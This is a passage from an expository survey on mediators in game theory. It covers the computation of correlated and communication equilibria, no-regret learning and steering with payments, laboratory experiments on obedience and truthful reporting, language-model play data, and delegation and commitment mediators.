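In a correlated equilibrium, what the mediator tells one agent must not depend on what the other agent knows. Zhang and Sandholm model this as a mediator that remembers only its exchange with the agent it is currently advising. To keep its recommendations correlated, such a mediator must first draw a complete list, with an action for every type of each agent, and then read its recommendations off that list. There are $2^{20}$ possible lists, as many as there were combinations of actions for 20 agents. The 400 numbers would still describe the result, but they must now all come from a single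 distribution over lists, and checking this is the hard part.

Their linear program treats the mediator as an extra player. It stays small because it considers only one agent's departures at a time, which is all that an equilibrium requires. But it still grows roughly with the square of the game tree's size, and in tests it was often slower than the methods for the NP-hard problem. The next table gives the highest welfare and the computing time for three of the test games. Zhang and Sandholm took the times in the second column from an earlier paper, so the comparison is rough.

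| Game and number of possible endings | Mediator that only recommends | Mediator that collects reports | The same, if agents can stay silent but not lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, 5,632 | 15.0 in 2.5 seconds | 0.82 in 17 minutes | 15.0 in 1.8 seconds |
| Ridesharing, 4,356 | 9.37 in 12.5 minutes | 9.59 in 3 minutes | 9.62 in 0.2 seconds |
| Ridesharing, 229,888 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Solved in 2.3 seconds |

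In the ridesharing games, the mediator that collects reports achieves higher welfare because it can pass information from one driver to the other. It does very badly in the smuggling game, where agents can lie to it. The mediator in the second column doesn't face this problem, because under the standard definition an agent can ignore the mediator but not deceive it. The last column shows how much welfare and speed a designer gains if agents can prove what they report.

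The game tree still becomes very large when there are many agents. If 20 agents each choose once between two actions, it has over a million endings. The method therefore suits long games among a few agents better than short games among many. The NP-hardness result also has exceptions. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) shows how to find the best equilibrium in polynomial time when there are only two agents, there are no chance events, and the agents must decide before play begins whether to follow the mediator throughout.

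### Learning the best rule

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, replaced the linear program with a contest. One player chooses the mediator's rule. The other, the deviator, looks for ways in which an agent could gain by lying or disobeying. The first player's score, which the deviator tries to lower, is

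$$\text{welfare if everyone follows the mediator}\;-\;\lambda\sum_i \big(\text{agent } i\text{'s gain from deviating}\big).$$

If the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, the best rule in this contest is the best equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, a mediator that always tells both agents to yield gets welfare of 12, but each agent could gain 1 by not yielding. This rule scores 11 with $\lambda=0.5$, which beats the 10.5 from the best correlated equilibrium, but only 10 with $\lambda=1$. The best correlated equilibrium wins only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3/4.

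The contest is zero-sum, so learning algorithms that have mastered poker can solve it. Zhang and colleagues compared their learning method with the linear program on 23 games, with a one-hour time limit and a tolerance of 1% of the payoff range. For communication equilibrium in one ridesharing game, learning took 4 seconds and the linear program took almost 9 minutes. Neither method finished on the six games with more than 250,000 nodes. The comparison somewhat favors learning, because its times are the best from several settings of the algorithm.

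Deep reinforcement learning is too imprecise to cope with the very large penalties that a large $\lambda$ produces. Zhang and colleagues therefore devised a second version that tests one welfare target at a time, raising it if some rule can meet it without giving any agent a reason to deviate, and lowering it otherwise. In Chicken, a target of 10 would pass and 11 would fail. They used this version to design a four-round auction for two bidders with limited budgets. The auction earned the seller about 1.1, while no second-price auction they considered earned more than 1. The deviator was a trained network, so it may have missed some profitable deviations.

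### When the mediator is unsure of the agents' costs

All of these methods assume that the mediator knows the agents' payoffs. If it is slightly wrong, agents that the best recommendations leave indifferent, as in Chicken, may disobey. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, build in a margin of safety. They assume that the mediator's estimate of what agent $i$ gains by obeying has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and they require each agent to obey with probability at least $\alpha$. The obedience condition becomes

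$$\text{estimated gain from obeying}\;\ge\; z_\alpha\,\sigma_i ,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is about 1.28 for a confidence level of 90%. The problem remains a linear program.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 in Chicken. Under the recommendations with the highest welfare, an agent told to yield has a 50% chance of preferring to push on. Under the safer but slightly less efficient recommendations given earlier (with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3), its estimated gain from yielding is 0.29, and it has a 92% chance of obeying.

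Im and colleagues simulated three queues of aircraft competing for two vertiports (landing sites for air taxis). Each queue could try to use either site, both or neither, so there were 64 joint actions. At intermediate confidence levels, costs were 30–35% lower than with recommendations that ignored the uncertainty. Very high confidence levels nearly eliminated disobedience, but costs eventually rose again because few recommendations satisfied such strict conditions. The guarantee applies to each agent separately, so if three agents' errors are independent and $\alpha$ is 90%, the chance that all three want to obey could be as low as 73%.

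*Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) handles bigger problems by considering only mixtures of Nash equilibria in which no agent randomises and each agent has the required margin of safety. In its simulations, five airlines decide which of their aircraft should leave the gate. With 9 aircraft, the full linear program took longer than the four minutes allowed for a decision, while the reduced method stayed well below that limit even with 14. When the airlines' costs were uncertain, the reduced method also led to less disobedience than the full program, with similar delays.

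These results are less impressive than they look. Nine aircraft give only 512 joint actions, which is small for a linear program, so the solver probably accounts for much of the slowness. The reduced method still found its pure Nash equilibria by checking every joint action, and a game may not have any.

A more basic limitation is that no mixture of Nash equilibria can have a lower total cost than its best equilibrium. The reduced method therefore selects one good Nash equilibrium, which the mediator could announce publicly. This loses the gain from private recommendations, and in Chicken the method would achieve welfare of only 9.

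### Agents that learn without a mediator

Agents that play the same game repeatedly can reach a correlated equilibrium without anyone computing it. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what the others did. Many simple learning algorithms guarantee that average regret per round tends to zero. If $a^t$ is the combination of actions in round $t$, this means that for every fixed action $b$,

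$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(b,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big]\;\le\;\text{a quantity that tends to zero.}$$

A mediator could pick one of the past rounds at random and recommend the actions from that round. The inequality means that agent $i$ would gain almost nothing by ignoring this mediator and always playing $b$. If the inequality holds for every agent, the record of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by committing to a fixed action *before* it hears its recommendation.

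A correlated equilibrium also requires that no agent gains by switching *after* it hears the recommendation. Agents reach this stricter kind if they have no regret about any substitution, such as playing $b$ every time they actually played $c$. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden describe a procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell that does this. An agent switches to another action with a probability proportional to its regret for not having played that action before. In games with two actions per agent, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

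The agents don't need the huge payoff table, because each tracks only how well its own actions would have done. But no one chooses which equilibrium they reach. In a version of the Stag Hunt in Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, learners that started close to the good equilibrium reached it, but those from the other three starting points ended up hunting hare. Barman and Ligett's result suggests that better learning algorithms won't fully solve this. Unless the doubted polynomial-time methods exist, no efficient procedure can guarantee an equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one in every game with a short description.

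### Steering learners with payments

A mediator that can pay agents can influence where the learners end up. In the steering scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the mediator pays each agent a small bonus for playing the target action and compensates it if the others fail to play theirs. In the Stag Hunt, the mediator could pay 5 to a hunter who goes for the stag alone. Hunting stag is then worth at least 5 whatever the other hunter does, compared with 3 for a hare, so agents that minimise regret learn to hunt stag. Once both do, the mediator no longer has to pay compensation. The bonus is needed in games where the target action would otherwise only tie with another.

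A fixed total budget isn't enough to guarantee success. Learners could play the bad equilibrium whenever it remained an equilibrium under the offered payments, and otherwise choose actions that earned them a substantial payment. They would eventually exhaust the budget and return to the bad equilibrium for good, with their average regret still tending to zero. The total budget therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, although the average payment per round can shrink toward zero.

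The average payment may shrink slowly. If two agents have payoffs between 0 and 1 and total regret of at most $\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, the theorem limits the average payment to about 0.18 per round over a million rounds and 0.06 over 100 million. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make these limits tight, so actual payments could be much lower.

Payments alone cannot steer agents to every equilibrium that involves randomising. If the mediator also sends recommendations, it can steer agents to any correlated or communication equilibrium by paying them to follow those recommendations. In a game where each agent acts once, the payments make following the recommendations a dominant strategy, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all the agents to ignore the mediator.

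In games played over time, steering agents is harder when the mediator sees only what they did, not what they would have done in other situations. No fixed cap on the payment per round then works for all games, and the guaranteed progress is much slower. The mediator must also know the agents' payoffs and a limit on their regret. It doesn't need to know the best equilibrium in advance if it can observe the agents' full strategies, because it can then compute that equilibrium while steering them towards it.

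## Do people and AI agents follow a mediator?

Recommendations are worth computing only if agents follow them. In theory, each agent should follow its recommendation if it expects the others to follow theirs. Economists have tested this mainly on students playing for small sums of money.

### Obedience in Chicken

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version of Chicken in which each player either yielded or pushed on. If both yielded, each got 39. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. If neither yielded, each got 3. With probability 0.25, the mediator told both players to yield. Otherwise it told one to yield and the other to push on, with each player equally likely to be told to yield. If both had always followed the recommendations, each would have earned about 31 on average, compared with 21 in the equilibrium where both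 randomise. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, report that players followed roughly 80% of the recommendations and earned well above 21 but less than 31.

To find out why people disobeyed, Cason and Sharma had them play against computer programs that always followed the recommendations they received. The people then obeyed too, even when another person received the program's earnings, so concern about a human opponent's pay does not explain the difference. Cason and Sharma conclude that people disobeyed because they doubted that the others would obey.

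Slight doubt that the other player will obey is enough to make ignoring a recommendation to yield the better choice. If everyone obeys, a player told to yield expects the other to yield with probability 0.4, and at that probability yielding and pushing on are worth the same. If everyone follows only 80% of recommendations, the probability rises to 0.44, which makes pushing on worth 22.8 and yielding 22.2.

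Duffy and Feltovich asked whether people's willingness to follow a mediator also depends on what it recommends. In their game, two players who both yield get 7 each. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the one who pushes on gets 9. If both push on, they get nothing. Pushing on has the higher expected payoff if the other player yields with probability above 0.6. Each of 192 students played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Duffy and Feltovich told the students how likely the mediator was to make each recommendation and that following it was optional.

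Each student saw recommendations from one of four distributions. The "good" one is a correlated equilibrium that gives players a higher payoff than any fair mixture of Nash equilibria. The "Nash" one just uses a coin toss to decide who yields. The "bad" one is also a correlated equilibrium, but it includes collisions. The "very good" one usually tells both players to yield. It is not an equilibrium, because a player told to yield would gain by pushing on.

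| Recommendations | Chance of "both yield" | Chance of "both push on" | Payoff if both obey | Followed "yield" | Followed "push on" | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73.2% | 73.5% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 77.7% | 56.7% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 63.1% | 47.7% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0.8 | 0 | 6.80 | 60.8% | 51.1% | 5.35 |
| None | | | | | | 5.39 |

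A player who ignored the mediator and randomised as in the mixed equilibrium would still follow a recommendation to "yield" 60% of the time and one to "push on" 40% of the time. Compared with those rates, the good and Nash recommendations clearly changed behaviour, and the other two had much less effect. Students learned to ignore the very good recommendations, which they would have followed if they had merely wanted to please the experimenter or reach the highest joint payoff.

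The bad recommendations failed even though obeying them was an equilibrium. If everyone obeys, a player who hears "push on" can expect the other to yield with probability 2/3, which is high enough to make pushing on worthwhile. At the rates in the table, the probability is about 0.595, which is slightly too low. Because some players disobeyed, the others no longer had a reason to obey, and everyone ended up with more than the mediator's plan would have given them.

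The good recommendations changed what people did, but raised the average payoff only from 5.39 to 5.44, and none of the differences in payoff between the four kinds of recommendation was statistically significant. We should expect such a small gain when people obey only some of the time. If two players each follow about 73% of their recommendations, independently of each other, their average payoff is about 5.4, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. The highest average came from the Nash recommendations, which a mediator could just as well announce in public. Their expected payoff if both players obey is slightly lower than that of the good recommendations, but a player told to yield loses 3 by disobeying, compared with 0.5 under the good recommendations.

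Students were more likely to obey the mediator if doing so had served them well in earlier rounds, but this explained only a small part of their behaviour.

### Unfair and unclear recommendations

Unequal payoffs, as well as doubt about the others, can cause disobedience. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) uses a game in which two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, the player who takes A gets a large payoff $M$ and the player who takes B gets a smaller payoff $n$. A mediator tosses a fair coin to decide who should take A. Obeying is an equilibrium in all six versions of the game, and both players have the same prospects before the toss.

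People nearly always followed a recommendation to take A. They followed a recommendation to take B less often when the gap between the payoffs was larger, or when $n$ was smaller and they lost less by disobeying. Doubt about the other player can't easily explain this, because someone told to take B knows that the other player was told to take A and will almost certainly obey. Choosing A as well means giving up an almost certain gain to leave both players with nothing.

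Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by a dislike of being behind. Suppose a player loses $\alpha$ for each unit by which the other is ahead. Obeying B is then worth $n-\alpha(M-n)$ and disobeying is worth 0, so the player obeys only if

$$\alpha\le\frac{n}{M-n}.$$

With payoffs of 13 and 7, people obey unless their dislike of being behind exceeds about 1.17, and most people obey. With payoffs of 13 and 1, the limit is about 0.08, so even a slight dislike of being behind is enough to make someone disobey. The model also predicts that people will ask for recommendations less often in the more unequal games, but the experiment showed no systematic difference.

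This result can be reconciled with Cason and Sharma's conclusion that social preferences were not the problem, because the games differ and a person can have both reasons to disobey. It is also consistent with the theory of correlated equilibrium, in which payoffs already include any concern for fairness. But a designer who uses monetary payoffs in the obedience conditions may be using the wrong numbers. An AI agent that bargains for a person could inherit the same dislike of unequal outcomes from its instructions.

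Recommendations must also be easy to understand. In theory, it doesn't matter whether a mediator names an action or sends a code for it, as long as everyone reads the code the same way. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) tested this with a game like the one between the two owners choosing a message format. Matching on one action gave the players 9 and 3, matching on the other gave them 3 and 9, and not matching gave both nothing. The mediator sent the same random message to both players, either the name of an action or one of two symbols with no agreed meaning.

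Players coordinated more easily when the message named an action, especially if they met a new partner each round. When the message was a symbol, they first had to develop a convention for what it meant, and different groups settled on different ones. Players who kept the same partner often ignored the mediator and took turns getting their favourite outcome. Taking turns gives each player 6 on average, the same as following the mediator, so a mediator adds little in such a game when the same agents meet repeatedly.

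### Honesty and peace in a bargaining conflict

When the mediator also collects reports, people have to report honestly as well as follow its recommendations. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested both using the conflict model from Hörner and colleagues described earlier. Two players divide 100 points. If they fight, only 70 points remain, and a strong player facing a weak one gets them all. Each player was strong with probability 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the other half.

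The 144 participants, mostly students, played under three arrangements, with new opponents each round:

- **Direct talk.** Each player told the other "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent. Both then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points, or walked out. They fought if either walked out or if the demands added up to more than 100.
- **Computer mediator.** Each player sent the same kind of message privately to a program, which proposed a division or withdrew. The players could accept or reject. The program followed the theoretically best rule, which the experimenters explained and kept on display.
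- **Human mediator.** Another participant did the program's job without any announced rule, and earned 60 points if both players accepted, 20 if either refused and 40 for withdrawing.

The next table shows how often weak players admitted being weak and how often players avoided a fight. The last column gives the theoretical prediction for the computer mediator.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Prediction |
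|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players honest, chance of being strong 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players honest, chance of being strong 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace, chance of being strong 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Peace, chance of being strong 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

As the theory predicts, confidentiality made weak players more honest, with about twice as many telling the truth to the computer mediator as to their opponent. But peace was no more common with the mediator than with direct talk, even though the comparison favoured the mediator. In theory, the best form of direct talk uses a public lottery, which the players did not have.

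Some of the fights happened because weak players lied about being strong. When both players claimed to be strong, the program often withdrew. When players were equally likely to be strong or weak, the other main cause of fights was that strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the proposals to split equally.

### Why small lies do so much damage

As calculated earlier, with equal odds and complete honesty, the best rule leaves a strong player indifferent between accepting an equal split and fighting. Now suppose that one weak player in ten claims to be strong. The program proposes an equal split to half of the pairs in which both players claim to be strong, but to three eighths of the pairs in which only one does. The probability that a strong player who is offered an equal split faces a weak opponent therefore rises from 43% to 44%. This raises the value of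 a fight from 50 to 50.3, so the strong player should reject the split.

That temptation is tiny, but it grows when other strong players give in to it. If they reject equal splits, accepting one changes the outcome only when the opponent is weak, and a strong player can take 70 from a weak opponent. All strong players should then reject. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect in equilibrium whenever the best rule hides the opponent's strength. Even if lies are extremely rare, the predicted rate of peace falls from 87.5% to about 56%. The same drop can happen when everyone is honest, if strong players expect one another to reject.

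The observed rate of 55% is close to that figure, but partly by coincidence. Many more weak players lied than in this example, while strong players who reported honestly still accepted 64% of equal splits. Most participants still came close to their best possible payoff. In the sessions with equal odds, 93% lost less than 5% of it through their choices when strong, and 64% did when weak. Mistakes that barely lowered a participant's own payoff were enough to cause many extra fights.

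A designer could accept a lower predicted rate of peace in exchange for a rule that still works when a few players lie. Casella and colleagues calculate that, when players are equally likely to be strong or weak, the best rule that does not hide the opponent's strength would produce peace 80% of the time. Under that rule, a few lies would not give honest strong players a reason to reject the mediator's proposals. They did not test the rule at those odds, but the best rule for their other sessions, where a third of players were strong, already had this property.

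Peace there reached only 46%, so removing the sudden collapse isn't enough. About three in ten strong players hid their strength from the program and then usually rejected its proposals. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak one either by agreement or by force, but the weak opponent got nothing instead of 30. Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that each player does strictly better by being honest and accepting proposals, even though this lowers the predicted rate of peace.

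Human mediators did worst. With equal odds, they withdrew in only 36% of the cases where both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50% for the program, and weak players were less honest with them. This fits the theory that a mediator who can't commit to withdrawing gives weak players less reason to tell the truth.

Mediation was more successful in an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), which Casella and colleagues summarise. Only one player had private information, and the mediator garbled that player's messages before passing them on. In theory, direct talk would have conveyed nothing. The mediator increased truthful reporting and moderately improved payoffs, but players again departed from equilibrium, which prevented the full gain. A mediator may have less to add where people are already honest with each other. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*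 (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), about 80% of people told each other the truth about their types without a mediator. Those players wanted to coordinate, whereas a weak player in a conflict is worse off for admitting weakness.

### Learning algorithms that receive signals

Simple learning algorithms have no views about fairness or about what their opponents believe, but they have a similar difficulty. Giordano and Nagata (2025), in *Outcome Selection with Algorithmic Learners*, a preliminary draft, gave private, correlated messages to algorithms that play the same game repeatedly. Each algorithm keeps a score $Q(a,m)$ for every action $a$ after every message $m$, and raises or lowers it according to the payoffs that the action has brought. After message $m$, it chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

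$$e^{\beta Q(a,m)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes it favour high-scoring actions more strongly. Nobody tells the algorithm what the messages mean.

In the simulations, the theoretically best distribution of messages rarely led the algorithms to the best correlated equilibrium. They often settled on a Nash equilibrium instead. Distributions that gave the agents a stronger incentive to follow their messages worked much more often, probably for the same reason that obedience was fragile in Cason and Sharma's game. If obeying and disobeying are worth the same, a learner's experience doesn't favor obeying, and early random variation can lead it away from obeying. A safety margin like the one described earlier for uncertain costs would therefore also help agents that have to discover the equilibrium for themselves.

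Signals may fail even in simple coordination games. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Lee-Penagos (2016) simulated adaptive agents in a game where they want to match but prefer different outcomes. The agents found ways to coordinate, some of them complex, without an outside signal. When there was a signal, they rarely reached a correlated equilibrium. These results concern particular learning rules. The steering methods described earlier can do better because they add payments.

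### Language models

A large set of decisions by recent language models appeared in October 2026. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-shot choices from six of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, in twelve games with two players and two actions each. They used these choices to test a way of predicting behaviour that doesn't assume perfect obedience. In the notation used earlier, they relax each obedience condition to

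$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\;\le\;\gamma_{i,a_i}.$$

The left side is what agent $i$ would gain by switching from $a_i$ to $b_i$, weighted by how often $a_i$ comes up. The slack, $\gamma_{i,a_i}$, is the most this weighted gain is allowed to be. If every slack is zero, this is the ordinary condition for a correlated equilibrium. The method picks the distribution closest to uniform among those that satisfy the relaxed conditions.

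Zhao and colleagues chose the slacks afterwards so that the prediction matched the observed play as closely as possible. They compared the result with logit quantal response equilibrium, a standard model in which players act independently and choose better actions more often, but not always. They measured prediction error with a statistic that is zero for a perfect fit. On published data from human players, their error was 57% lower than the standard model's, but for pairs of language models it was only 3% lower. Both methods had much larger errors for language models (about 0.24) than for people (less than 0.01).

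These figures are not evidence that language models obey mediators, because the design had no mediator and the models received no recommendations. A slack here describes play *as if* the actions had been recommended. Two models that each choose once, without exchanging messages, also have no shared signal to correlate their choices. The closer fit is weak evidence too, because the method adjusts four slacks to each of these games, while a game with four possible outcomes has only three independent frequencies. For people paired with models, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the two sides' separate frequencies instead of having them play each other, and the standard model predicted those results better.

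Other studies combine mediation with language models but address different questions. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares a language model mediator with a human mediator and with no mediator in disputes between buyers and sellers. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses models as the disputants and varies whether they compete, compromise or avoid conflict.

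It is therefore still unclear whether a language model follows a private recommendation because doing so is in its interest, and whether it reports its type truthfully to a mediator when it would gain by lying. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model might follow a recommendation out of habit even when it would gain by disobeying. A dishonest mediator could easily exploit such a model. Duffy and Feltovich's design could test for this habit if it included the very good recommendations, because compliance with good recommendations alone would not show whether a model was acting from habit or in its own interest. To test whether models report truthfully, researchers could give them Casella and colleagues' conflict and compare what they tell the mediator with what they tell each other.

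## Letting a mediator act for the agents

A mediator that recommends actions depends on the agents following its recommendations, and nobody yet knows whether language models follow them for the right reasons. A delegation mediator avoids this problem by choosing moves for the agents that delegate to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the general theory in 2009.

### Why delegating is weakly dominant

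In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator described earlier cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The option to delegate adds a third row and column to the payoff table. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
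| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are three cases to check:

- If the other agent cooperates on its own, the mediator defects for the agent that delegated, which gets 3. Defecting in person also yields 3, and cooperating yields 2.
- If the other agent defects on its own, the mediator again defects, for a payoff of 1. Defecting in person yields the same, and cooperating yields 0.
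- If the other agent delegates, delegating yields 2, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant. Recommendations fail in this game because an agent told to cooperate can defect against a partner that still cooperates. When agents can delegate to the mediator, an agent can defect only by staying out, and the mediator then defects for the partner that delegated.

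Delegating only weakly dominates defecting. If each agent is certain that the other will defect, neither gains by delegating, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because if the other agent delegates with probability $q$, delegating is worth $q$ more than defecting. But if delegating carries a fee of $c$, it is better only when $q$ is greater than $c$, so two agents that expect each other to defect will strictly prefer to defect.

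The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) uses the same rule for every game. Each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it. The mediator then looks for the actions that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can safely submit "defect" and delegate, and the mediator will cooperate for both.

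### What acting adds to recommending

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, define a mediator as a list of probability distributions, one for each group of agents that might delegate. Let $\psi_N$ be the distribution over joint actions when everyone delegates, and $\psi_{N\setminus i}$ the distribution over the others' actions when only agent $i$ stays out. Delegation by everyone is an equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every action $b_i$ that it could take on its own,

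$$\sum_{a}\psi_N(a)\,u_i(a)\;\ge\;\sum_{a_{-i}}\psi_{N\setminus i}(a_{-i})\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

In the obedience conditions, the others' actions stay the same when an agent disobeys. A mediator that acts for the agents can change the others' actions when one agent drops out, and can choose the actions that hurt that agent most. It can therefore achieve any outcome that gives each agent at least as much as the agent could secure against all the others acting together. It can also reproduce any correlated equilibrium by choosing the remaining agents' actions as before when one drops out.

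In Chicken, private recommendations raise welfare to at most 10.5. A delegation mediator can reach the maximum of 12 by yielding for both agents if both delegate and pushing on for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that stays out then gets at most 2 instead of 6. But delegating is not dominant here, because if the other agent stays out and pushes on, an agent that delegates collides and gets 0, when it could have had 2 by yielding in person. The equilibrium without the mediator, in which one agent always pushes on and the other always yields, therefore remains.

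In an example from Davis and colleagues, a mediator reduces the total cost of running ten agents' jobs from 10 to 1.1. Each agent has one job and can use either of two servers. The slow server always costs its user 1.1. The fast server costs nothing unless all ten agents use it, in which case it costs each of them 1. Because the fast server costs an agent less whatever the others do, recommendations cannot move anyone off it, and the total cost is 10. If all ten delegate, a mediator can pick one agent at random for the slow server and put the rest on the fast one. If anyone stays out, it puts every delegated job on the fast server. If the other nine delegate, an agent's cost is therefore 0.11 on average if it delegates too and at least 1 if it stays out.

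Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a mediator can reach the highest possible welfare in every symmetric game, where the agents have the same actions and payoffs and differ only in name. The following argument covers departures by one agent at a time. The mediator finds the best combination of actions and assigns the parts at random, which gives each of the $n$ agents an equal share of the maximum welfare $W$, or $W/n$. Every finite symmetric game has a Nash equilibrium in which all the agents use the same strategy and get the same payoff, which cannot exceed $W/n$. If one agent stays out, the mediator plays that strategy for the others, so the absent agent gets at most the equilibrium payoff.

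Agents that differ are harder for a mediator to satisfy. Davis and colleagues studied jobs of different sizes on servers whose delay is proportional to their load. With two jobs and two servers, the total delay under the best mediator, weighted by job size, can be up to 21% above the minimum. Under the best recommendations, it can be up to a third higher than under the best mediator. If delay can be any increasing function of load, then in some games with different-sized jobs a mediator does no better than the best Nash equilibrium.

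### Stability against coalitions

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in groups of agents that change their strategies together. An equilibrium is strong if no group can do this in a way that benefits all its members. Few games have a strong equilibrium without a mediator, but Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that mediators can create one in a wide range of games.

Mutual delegation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strong. The two agents already get the maximum total payoff of 4, so if they leave the mediator together, one can gain only if the other loses. Mutual delegation is also strong in a three-agent game in which each agent can put 1 unit into a pot that doubles and is then split equally. Suppose the mediator contributes for everyone if all three delegate, and for nobody otherwise. Each agent gets a net payoff of 1 by delegating, while two agents that leave together can get at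 most 1/3 each, by both contributing on their own.

But a mediator cannot always keep agents from leaving. Suppose three agents each name one of the others, and any two that name each other split a prize of 3. A mediator that treats the agents alike can give each of them at most 1 on average. Any two can leave, name each other and get 1.5 each, and nothing the mediator does for the third can stop them. With four agents, the mediator can form two pairs, so each agent gets 1.5 and no two can gain by leaving.

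How much a mediator can achieve also depends on the information it has about the agents' behaviour. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different information. They identify a natural class of mediators that can implement fair and efficient outcomes with an even stricter form of stability against coalitions.

### Commitments without a central mediator

Agents can also divide the mediator's job among representatives who each act for only one agent. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of whom may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for the same reasons that delegating to the mediator is.

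Conditional commitments can easily become circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of the resulting action. For example, a flexible lawyer needs to know only what kind of lawyer is on the other side, not what that lawyer will end up doing.

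Their theorem states that, in any two-player game with finitely many actions, voluntary commitments can support every average payoff that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Each player submits a plan (a probability distribution over joint actions), a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remainder to draw a joint action from the plan.
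3. If the plans differ, or if either player declines to commit, both fallback actions apply.

The second step is the jointly controlled lottery from the discussion of direct talk, so neither player can bias the draw. The fallback holds the other player to its minimum payoff, which deters it from submitting a different plan. In one of their examples, each player can fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get 0 each. Each player does better by fighting whatever the other does, so recommendations alone can get them only 2 each. With commitments, the players can draw lots for who gives way and get 5 each on average.

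The theorem permits many equilibria, including bad ones, and the players must submit the same plan. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the two to agree on a contract by talking first. Direct talk could not resolve the underlying conflict, but it helps here because choosing a contract is a coordination problem.

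Commitments can also carry information. In another of their examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two players to dig it up. Each player lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there. They can't talk, and without commitments they find it at most two-thirds of the time. With commitments, each player can choose between two devices. A "stubborn" device always goes to its owner's home. A "flexible" one goes to the other player's home if that player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible. Each player picks "stubborn" if the treasure is at home and "flexible" otherwise, so they always meet at the treasure.

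These two players have no reason to deceive each other. Agents who do have a reason still need an incentive to be truthful, even if commitment means they need no incentive to obey. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that agents who commit after learning their types can achieve every feasible payoff that gives each type at least its guaranteed minimum and lets no type gain by imitating another. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that let agents reveal private information conditionally, and identifies conditions under which these agents can reach efficient outcomes without a third party.

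### What has to be enforced

A delegation mediator must control the moves that agents hand over to it, but it doesn't need the power to make agents take part, or to pay or punish them outside the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that could delegate and then secretly defect would get 3, because the mediator would still cooperate for its partner. In the server example, the agent sent to the slow server loses 1.1 and would lose only 1 if it could switch back. So once an agent has delegated, only the mediator should be able to submit that agent's move.

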